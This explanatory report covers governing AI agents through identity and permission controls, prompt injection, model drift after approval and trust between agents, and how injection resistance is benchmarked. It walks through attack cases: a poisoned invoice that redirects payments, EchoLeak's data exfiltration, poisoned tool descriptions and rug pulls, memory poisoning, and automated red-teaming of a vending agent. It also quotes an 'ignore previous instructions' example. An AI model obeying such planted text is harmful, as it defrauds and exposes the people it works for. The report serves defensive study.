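# Open problems in governing AI agents: prompt injection, model drift and trust between agents

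## What identity and permission controls do for an AI agent, and what they cannot do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, use tools and act on the results. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, offers a working definition in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026): a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Such systems range from one assistant with a few tools to layers of agents that hand work to each other. An agent's deployer is the organisation that runs it and sets its task and permissions. The model usually belongs to a different company, the provider, which serves it to many deployers at once.

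Deployers govern agents largely with methods they already used for employees and ordinary software. They give the agent an identity, limit what it may do and keep a record of what it did. These identity controls establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what permissions. They prevent a good deal of harm and make the rest easier to investigate, but they do not determine whether the agent's action was the right one. An agent can keep its identity, stay within its permissions and still do damage if text it reads redirects it, if the model behind it changes after the deployer approves it, or if another agent it relies on is compromised, mistaken or working for someone else.

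### The loop and its parts

An agent works in repeated turns of planning, acting and observing. At each turn the surrounding software, which engineers often call the harness, sends text to the model, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, with the details filled in. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next turn. Because the model can act on a bank account or a database only through these requests, the harness is a natural place to check and log what the agent does.

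Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier turns or tasks. The context is all the text the model receives at once: the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the results of earlier steps. The model works only from this text and what it learned in training. When an agent reads a stranger's email, the email enters the same context as the deployer's instructions, and models do not reliably distinguish the two.

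Suppose a company that makes pumps has an AI purchasing agent. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, checks each invoice against the order and delivery records, and exchanges messages with some suppliers' agents. It pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros without approval, but a person in the finance department must approve larger ones. Its tools are a mailbox, the order and delivery records, the payment system, and a register of suppliers and their bank details, which it may update.

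### From login to log

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. The quick way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's password or session. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), a submission from an identity-standards body to the US standards agency, describes this practice as the most pressing threat to agents today. It cites members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants go through email and files under a partner's login, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The audit record then attributes the agents' actions to employees. The members give no counts, so their reports show that the practice exists in regulated industries but not how common it is. The submission's main recommendation is that every agent have its own credentials, with a verifiable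 link to the person or organisation it acts for.

Authorisation determines what the agent may do, and on whose behalf. Most systems handle it with OAuth, a standard that lets software act for a person without holding that person's password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of a common protocol for agents, describes the steps. When the agent's software first calls a protected system, the system refuses and directs it to an authorisation server, where a person signs in and consents. The server then issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request. Each token is issued for one system and any other system must reject it, so a thief who steals the purchasing agent's mailbox token cannot use it to make a payment.

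Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task needs. OAuth expresses these as named scopes, such as one that allows reading files but not writing them. If the agent attempts something outside its scopes, the system refuses and identifies the missing scope, which the software can then request from the authorisation server. Having to ask protects the deployer only if someone considers the request. The OpenID Foundation's group warns that people who face hundreds of approvals in a session click "allow" by reflex. It would prefer that they set the rules in advance for the authorisation system to enforce.

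Credentials should also expire quickly, to limit the damage if they are stolen. The group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, and reports a production system whose tokens lasted four months, long enough to serve as permanent keys. If each agent has its own identity, the deployer can also cut off one that misbehaves without locking out the employee it works for.

The OpenID Foundation's group wants logs to show which authority issued a token, which agent received it, which person was behind the request, what the token covered and for how long, whether anyone narrowed its scope along the way, and what the receiving system decided. An investigator needs all of this to reconstruct who authorised what.

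Many deployers don't meet this standard. Identity teams told the group that they get days, not months, to connect an agent, and fall back on static keys. The Model Context Protocol also leaves authorisation optional. But suppose the pump company has done everything properly.

### Two protocols, one for tools and one for other agents

The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data. The agent's software gets a list of tools from a server, puts their descriptions into the model's context, calls a tool by name and receives the result. According to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In the version released that day, remote requests carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway in front of the server can allow or refuse a call without opening its contents. The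 gateway can stop an agent that should not make payments from calling the payment tool, but it cannot check whether the invoice behind a payment is genuine.

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol that connects agents to one another. The A2A project recommends using MCP for tools and A2A for agents. Google published the protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Its present home is the Agentic AI Foundation, which says more than 150 organisations support it. An agent publishes a card that describes it and its capabilities. Other agents read the card, send messages, open tasks and receive the finished work, which the protocol calls artifacts. The A2A specification makes "opaque execution" a principle, meaning that agents cooperate without sharing their plans or the workings of their tools. Two companies can therefore do business without exposing their internal systems,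 but each has little idea of how the other arrived at its answer.

### One payment, and three that go wrong

A supplier emails an invoice for 200 valves at 21 euros each, 4,200 euros in all. The purchasing agent reads it, finds the order and a delivery record for 200 valves, and requests a payment to the account in the supplier register. The payment system checks that the agent's token comes from the company's authorisation server, is meant for this system, has not expired and covers payments. It also checks that the amount is below the 5,000-euro limit. It then makes the payment and records it in the log.

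A month later, an auditor can tell from that entry that the purchasing agent, not an employee, made the payment, that it acted under authority granted by the head of purchasing, and that this authority was in force at the time and covered the amount. If the agent had used a borrowed login, the auditor could not establish any of this. The entry does not show whether the agent had good reason to pay.

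Now change one fact at a time and leave the controls alone.

Suppose first that an attacker has written in the invoice that the supplier has changed banks and the register needs a new account number. The model takes this as an instruction, and the agent updates the register and pays 4,200 euros to the attacker. This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model takes text as an instruction that its user or deployer did not give. It is indirect here because the text is in content that the agent reads. The agent had permission to update the register and make the payment, its tokens were valid, and the amount was under the limit. The limit capped the loss on this invoice but would not stop the next one, and twenty such invoices come to 84,000 euros. The company could take away the agent's right to edit the register, and probably should, but then an employee has to make every genuine change,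 and the attacker only has to deceive that employee.

The second case has no attacker. The company tested and approved the agent in March. In June the provider replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one under the same name. Under the company's instructions, the old model withheld payment on any invoice when part of the delivery was missing. Given the same instructions, the new model pays in full. When 120 of the 200 valves arrive, the company pays 4,200 euros for goods worth 2,520. The payment system accepts the payment because the credentials belong to the agent and its deployer, and neither has changed.

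In the third case, the company has agreed to pay one supplier on dispatch, and that supplier's agent reports over A2A that all 200 valves have left the warehouse when none have. The supplier's stock records may be wrong, someone may have taken over its agent, or the supplier may be lying to get paid early. Authentication correctly confirms that the message came from the supplier's agent, but it doesn't check whether the valves have shipped, so the purchasing agent pays.

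An access check compares a request with a set of permissions. An OAuth scope, for example, cannot specify that a supplier is telling the truth or that the model still interprets its instructions as it used to.

### What practitioners list as unresolved

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web software, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts helped develop. One of the ten risks, identity and privilege abuse, covers failures of identity controls themselves, as when an agent inherits a credential that nobody meant it to have. Several others can occur while those controls work. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), attached a named incident to six of the ten risks, but none to insecure communication between agents or cascading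 failures, the two closest to the supplier's false report. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP's 2026 report on the state of agent security documents real vulnerabilities and breaches for nearly every category.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the list's leaders, is more explicit about permissions. It describes "tool misuse", in which legitimate tools do harm through sequences of actions that stay "in policy". In the EchoLeak exploit, a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data using the victim's own permissions. Sotiropoulos concludes that zero trust, the security approach of verifying every request afresh, still matters but is not enough alone. In another example, close to the pump company's case, a false entry in an assistant's memory leads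 it to tell a finance operator that a supplier payment meets policy, and the operator approves the fraudulent payment. The pump company's human approval for payments above 5,000 euros could fail in the same way if the approver relies on the agent's account of the invoice.

The OpenID Foundation's group lists different gaps, most of them about what an identity ought to include. The group considers it unresolved whether an agent keeps its identity or receives a new one when its deployer updates it. Two agents on the same model may behave differently if they have different system prompts, but existing identity frameworks cannot represent the difference. If an agent serves a chat channel whose members have different access rights, no standard determines whose rights apply. Delegation, which means passing a task to another agent with some of the authority it needs, makes requests harder to trace.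 After several hand-offs, the last system may be able to identify only the last agent, and not the person who started the chain. Authentication between agents of different organisations "remains unsolved", in the group's words, and an agent has no standard way to judge another's trustworthiness before handing it sensitive work.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees that existing identity standards fit agents badly, because their designers assumed predictable software and a single party behind each session. It also wants better tests of resistance to attack, benchmarks for reliability on sensitive tasks without an attack, ways to monitor long workflows without invading users' privacy, and forms of human oversight that do not wear people out. It doubts how far least privilege can go, because much of an agent's value lies in recurring work. Permissions that lapse after each task are safer, but the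 purchasing agent, for example, needs its payment permission again the next day.

The OpenID Foundation's group emphasises shared infrastructure that lets one organisation automatically verify another's agents, tools and credential issuers. It acknowledges that its framework for this, OpenID Federation, does not address prompt injection, and it leaves the hardening of models to others, noting that even a model that resisted every injection would be dangerous with excessive privileges. The Frontier Model Forum devotes far more of its brief to injection. It recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, set outside the model's reasoning so that no text in the context can override them. The brief covers trust between agents much less, mostly as a complication for monitoring and oversight.

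The documents differ most on how to treat a model that changes after approval. Sotiropoulos lists "behavioural drift" among the causes of rogue agents, along with repeated injections and compromised components, and advises deployers to pin versions and watch for changes in behaviour. The Top 10 has no separate entry for a provider's routine update. The OpenID Foundation's group treats the matter only as a question about credentials, asking whether an updated agent is still the same agent. The Frontier Model Forum does not list model changes among its open problems. Its members are the companies that update the models, which may help explain the omission, though the brief is about security and a routine update is not an attack.

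## How text that an agent reads can take over its actions

The pump company's agent paid an attacker because the model treated a line in an invoice as an instruction. Providers try to prevent this by telling the model whose text to obey, but this works badly because of the form in which a model receives text.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives its context as one long text, which software splits into tokens (short pieces of words, unrelated to OAuth access tokens). The model computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the text and repeats. It generates a request to make a payment the same way it generates a sentence in a summary, and any token in the context can influence that request, no matter who wrote the token.

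Databases had a similar problem, called SQL injection after SQL, the language programs use to query them. Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier and pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command so that it reads or deletes records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database determines what the command does before the visitor's text fills the slot. The database then treats that text only as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

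Language models have no separate slot for data. David C makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He writes that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can keep the two apart, whereas inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can filter out suspected attacks, train models to give priority to real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but he argues that all of these methods try to impose a distinction the technology does not have. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases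 and few had protected them.

His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. Models do receive markers that show which text came from the deployer, the user or a tool, and providers train models to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use the markers to tell the sources apart. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including the user, a tool and the model's own reasoning, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. When the conversation was correctly marked, the text written as the model's reasoning scored an average of 85 per cent as reasoning. When they marked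 the whole conversation as user input, the same text still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user input.

The style of the text outweighed its marker. Text that sounded like a user's also registered mostly as user text when it came from a tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, 2 per cent succeeded where the classifier found the least confusion of this kind and 70 per cent where it found the most. The study is good evidence that the markers in present models are a weak boundary, but it doesn't show whether someone could train or build a model in which they are a strong one.

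### The confusable deputy

David C would rather designers stopped thinking of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", adapting an older idea from computer security. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

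The compiler "serves two masters", in Hardy's words, and could not specify whose authority it was using for each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one they did not have.

The purchasing agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier has no right to change the register of bank details, but the agent does, and it acts on text from suppliers. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here. Tymshare's programmers could give each part of the compiler the proper authority because they knew which part wrote statistics and which wrote the user's output. A model's request to update the register depends on its whole context, so the harness can't determine from the request whether the company's instructions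 or a supplier's email caused it. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can obtain any tool call the model is able to make, and to put most of their effort into limits that ordinary software enforces. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

### Direct and indirect injection, and the ways in

In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model. For example, an employee might tell the purchasing agent to forget the approval rule for large invoices. Identity controls help somewhat here, because they establish who typed the instruction. In an indirect injection, such as the one in the invoice, the attacker has no login. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The applicant never makes a request to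 the system, so the system has nobody to authenticate.

According to the short history in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That year, Perez and Ribeiro described two aims of such attacks, replacing the model's task and extracting its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its rules.

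An agent that works with other people's material can be attacked through many kinds of content. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's browser agent, lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages. OpenAI had trained a model to search for such attacks, and one attack it found used an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

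Files and tools can carry instructions too. Coding agents often look for a file of standing instructions in the folder where they work. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that in October 2026 the security firm Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's downloads folder and stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The firm reproduced the attack with two leading coding agents. It thinks there is nothing to patch, because the agents are meant to follow such files. Tool descriptions work in a similar way, because the harness puts them into the context before the agent calls any tool.

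An instruction that reaches the agent's memory can outlast the task in which it arrived. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes a test in which a user without special privileges sent an agent a series of ordinary chat messages. The agent's long-term memory gradually filled with notes in the user's favour, until it ranked that user's requests above its own rules and ran a command it had earlier refused. Check Point classes this as poisoning rather than prompt injection because the effect persists between sessions. According to the report, Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links being used to write notes into assistants' memories that told them to treat the company as a trusted source. If the purchasing agent's memory held a false note that changes to one supplier's bank details need no checking, the note would affect every later invoice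 from that supplier.

### An injected invoice, step by step

Suppose the attacker's invoice arrives as a PDF file, with the false bank details in small grey text under the total.

| What happens | Identity control that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the email and the PDF | Access token for the mailbox, with a scope for reading | Valid |
| The harness adds the text of the PDF to the context | None, because no protected system receives a request | No check |
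| The model requests a new account number in the register | Access token for the register, with a scope for updates | Valid |
| The model requests a payment of 4,200 euros | Access token for the payment system, its expiry and scope, and the 5,000-euro limit | Valid and under the limit |
| The payment system pays the account in the register | Log entry with the agent, the authority behind it and the amount | Complete and accurate |

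The attack succeeds when the text enters the agent's context, and no access check applies at that point. Shorter-lived access tokens would not help, because the agent makes every request itself and can finish within minutes. An investigator could not find the cause from the log unless the company also kept the text the model read. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output.

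### A leaking assistant and a tool that can change

The EchoLeak exploit worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can read. Researchers at Aim Security built it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. As Reddy and Gujral reconstruct it, the attacker only had to send an email worded like a normal request to a colleague, which Microsoft's injection filter missed. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions in it. It put confidential data inside a web address in its answer, and the employee's software contacted that address automatically when displaying the answer, sending the data out without the employee clicking anything.

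Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers in May 2025 and listed it in June as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, but EchoLeak shows that indirect injection could get through several layers of protection in a widely used commercial product.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, describes attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. Users often see only a tool's name or a short summary, while the model receives the full description. In one experiment, the researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to a tool that supposedly added numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led Cursor to read the user's private keys and send them to the tool's server. In another experiment,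 the same kind of tool changed how the assistant used a trusted email tool from a different server, so that every email went to the attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer also pointed out that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, which they called a rug pull. The pump company might approve a currency converter in March based on a harmless description, and in June the same server, with the same identity and valid credentials, might supply a different description. Their remedy is pinning, in which the agent's software stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved description, and refuses the tool if the fingerprint no longer matches.

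Pinning protects a deployer only if the approved version was harmless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security checked 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers and "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents. Of the malicious MCP servers, 82 per cent were already malicious in the first version that Ox observed, so there was no clean version to pin. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22 per cent of the servers it flagged. Two thirds of the servers ran on the publisher's own machines, where a customer cannot verify the code, and a fingerprint of the description does not reveal a change in that code.

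### How often attacks occur

Most counts of prompt injections come from the public web, which is easy to search. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to discard tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in a million. They also used two search services for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387.

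Few of these resemble the attack on the pump company. About four fifths of the injections in the crawl came from the sites' own operators. Roughly 4,000 of the full set were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to detect bots and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. About 70 per cent of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing injections, small models complied in up to 8 per cent of trials on plain text, but in about 1 per cent or less when the input kept the page's structure.

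Google published a similar search in April 2026, using pattern matching, then classification by its Gemini model, then human review. It too found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI agents away, with a small number of injections aimed at stealing data or deleting files. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute number and described the attacks as unsophisticated. Both searches looked for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would probably miss an injection that reads like ordinary business correspondence, as EchoLeak's did. Neither search covered email, where the purchasing agent is most exposed.

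Check Point's figures come from prompts inspected by its own security products. The share of prompts in which these products detected a long malicious text rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent, while the share with short ones stayed broadly stable. The company interprets this as a sign of indirect injection, because long texts are more typical of documents and web pages than of what users type. That is plausible, but Check Point also notes that prompts have grown as agents take in more outside content, so part of the rise may come from agents reading more rather than from more attacks per document. The figures count detections, not successful attacks, and Check Point sells the products that made the detections.

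Security firms have also documented individual cases of criminal use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 the first case it had observed of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The cases most similar to the pump company's are two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler documented in July 2026, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

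### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI treats prompt injection as a relative of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up money or access. In its December 2025 post, it wrote that injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, uses the comparison as a design principle. They report that models have become less vulnerable to blunt commands, and that the most effective attacks now give the model a believable story. One email, disguised as a follow-up on a company restructuring, asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one user request.

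If attacks work by deceiving the agent, Shadwell and Spânu argue, a filter in front of it has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to recognise it. Companies already face this problem with customer-service staff, whom some customers try to deceive. They give staff rules, expect some of them to be fooled anyway, and cap the refunds each person can grant. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an AI agent that a human agent would have in the same situation.

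The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit people's inattention, trust and time pressure, and training can help people resist them. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the models' architecture, which only their makers can change, so in The Decoder's view OpenAI shifts responsibility to users by making the comparison, or at least makes the failures seem acceptable. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that searching for attacks and training against them catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic.

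In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer. No worker would do it, they write, yet language models do. OpenAI says newer models resist such blunt orders better, but the example still illustrates a difference between people and models that the comparison with fraud leaves out. People know that a customer is not their manager, however the customer phrases the order. Schneier and Raghavan attribute models' overconfidence to training choices, but hold that resistance to injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science", in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes.

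The Decoder's charge about responsibility fits the December post better than the March one. In December OpenAI advised users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, review confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. In March Shadwell and Spânu put the burden on the system's designer. Their advice also suits the pump company, since a false notice of new bank details is an old fraud that deceives human clerks too. The company can require a phone call to a known number at the supplier before a clerk or agent changes the register. But text hidden from human eyes in a PDF can deceive an agent and not a clerk. A clerk who has lost money to a false invoice will also be warier of the next one, whereas the pump company cannot retrain the model. Until the provider changes the model, an invoice that deceives the company's agent may deceive other companies' agents that use it.

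## How well models resist prompt injection, and how that is measured

Providers train their models to disregard instructions like the one in the pump company's invoice, and the models have become much better at it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's July report on its pre-release tests, reports that about one in 500 individual attempts succeeded when it tested Claude Opus 5 with a set of strong attacks. How useful that rate is to the pump company depends on who chose the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had and what the testers counted as a success.

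### Training a model to rank its sources

Training usually starts by ranking sources of instructions by authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above text that tools return. They trained a model on examples in which a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one. The correct answer was the one the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For the purchasing agent, such an example would pair the task of checking an invoice with an invoice containing an instruction to use a new account number, which the agent should ignore. In other examples the lower-ranked instruction fits the task, and the model learns to comply.

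Training a model on example attacks makes it more likely to obey the right source, but it doesn't create the separate slot for data that a database has. A model learns best to resist attacks that resemble its examples, so the provider needs many varied examples. Human red-teamers, who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, can't write enough of them, so providers have begun to train models to do the attacking.

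An automated attacker learns by reinforcement learning, making many attempts and shifting towards those that earn a reward for working. The reward depends on judging whether an attack worked, which is harder for injection than for other attacks because an injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, from a reply in the wrong language to a leaked file. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that no single grader covers this range, and instead generates rewards automatically to suit each goal. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) describes self-play, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The method improved models' safety by up to 95 per cent across 12 benchmarks, though these covered safety in general rather than prompt injection in particular.

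OpenAI applied self-play to injection on a much larger scale. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest runs for refining a finished model. Each exercise simulates a task and specifies what the attacker controls, such as an email's body, a web page's banner or a tool's output, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defending models are rewarded for both resisting the attack and completing the original task, because an agent could otherwise avoid injections in invoices, for example, by refusing to read them. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

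OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public competition in which people had tried to hijack agents. The attacker GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human participants. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

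OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against the strongest version, Sol, 0.05 per cent of the time. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injection, Sol fails a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. One class of attack, which uses a fake version of a model's reasoning, worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10 per cent of the time on Sol. That fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models recognise their own reasoning largely by its style. OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in refusals of legitimate requests.

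All these gains concern direct injection, but the pump company has more to fear from text in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed more often when they arrive through tools and outside content. In Anthropic's benchmark of indirect attacks on both companies' models, attackers got through to Sol within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time, against 20.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI but has no obvious reason to understate the difference between two OpenAI models. More likely, resistance to GPT-Red carried over only slightly to attacks devised by people. On several of OpenAI's own indirect benchmarks, for browsing and developer tools, its latest models resist more than 97 per cent of attacks.

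How well such training generalizes probably depends on how varied the attackers are. *RETA*, a June 2026 paper, provides further evidence that training against varied attackers helps.

### One attempt and many

An attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two measures can give very different results. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 in its "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it answers, 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

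Testers also define success differently. Anthropic's figure of one in 500 comes from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. The benchmark grew out of the public competition that OpenAI later copied, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* An attack counted only if it made the agent do something harmful without the user noticing. In a post for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3 per cent of the time. No model was immune. The rate would have been higher if the test had also counted harmful acts that the user could notice.

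For the benchmark, participants attacked agents in 28 new scenarios, including leaks of private data and unintended payments. The benchmark's makers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Testers report the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called the success rate at k attempts.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 5, p is 0.2 per cent, so the formula gives a success rate of about 3 per cent at 15 attempts, but Anthropic reported 2.0 per cent. The formula also overestimates the rate for other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.5, whose results on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

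| Model | Rate at one attempt | Attempts | Rate if attempts were independent | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Rounding accounts for some of the gap in the first two rows. The true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 could be as low as 0.15 per cent, but even then at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 2.2 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.8, the lowest possible rate is 0.45 per cent, which gives 6.5 per cent. The gaps in the other rows are too large for rounding to matter.

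A better explanation is that a model's failures are concentrated in some scenarios. Suppose Opus 5 never failed in 27 of the benchmark's 28 scenarios and failed on 5.6 per cent of attempts in the remaining one. Its average failure rate at one attempt would be 0.2 per cent. An attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed 58 per cent of the time in the weak scenario and never in the others, for an average of 2.1 per cent, close to what Anthropic reported. Many other patterns would fit, but whenever some scenarios are weaker than others, the average at k attempts is lower than the formula gives. Extra attempts achieve nothing in scenarios where the model never fails, and add little where the attacker has probably succeeded already.

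In Anthropic's coding test, successful attacks were also concentrated in some scenarios. If attacks had succeeded at the average rate of 0.56 per cent in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 of the 40, but the attacker broke 13. In a test where agents operated a computer through its screen, all the successful attacks against Opus 5 came in one scenario out of 14. The average success rate across the 14 was 0.54 per cent, so between 7 and 8 per cent of attempts succeeded in that one scenario.

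For a deployer, this means that most tasks may be safer than the average suggests and one may be far worse. In its findings on agent hijacking, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends looking at results for each task as well as the aggregate. *LivePI*, a benchmark that plants attacks in realistic channels such as email, found overall attack success rates between 10.7 and 29.6 per cent for five recent models, but injections through group chats reached 100 per cent. If the pump company connected its agent to a chat channel shared with suppliers, the overall rate would badly understate the risk.

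### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios against Claude Opus 5 working in a web browser. That result depended on two safeguards around the model, one that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

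Even with the safeguards on, seeing no successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If attackers could succeed in a fraction p of all scenarios like these, the probability of seeing no success in 129 would be (1 − p)^129, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 2.3 per cent. The test therefore can't rule out smaller values of p at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An approximation called the rule of three states that after n trials without an event, the true rate may be as high as about 3/n. Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent.

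The rule also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will meet. The limit of 2.3 per cent therefore applies only to browser tasks and attacks like those in the test, not to a supplier's PDF or a kind of attack nobody had thought of when Anthropic ran the test.

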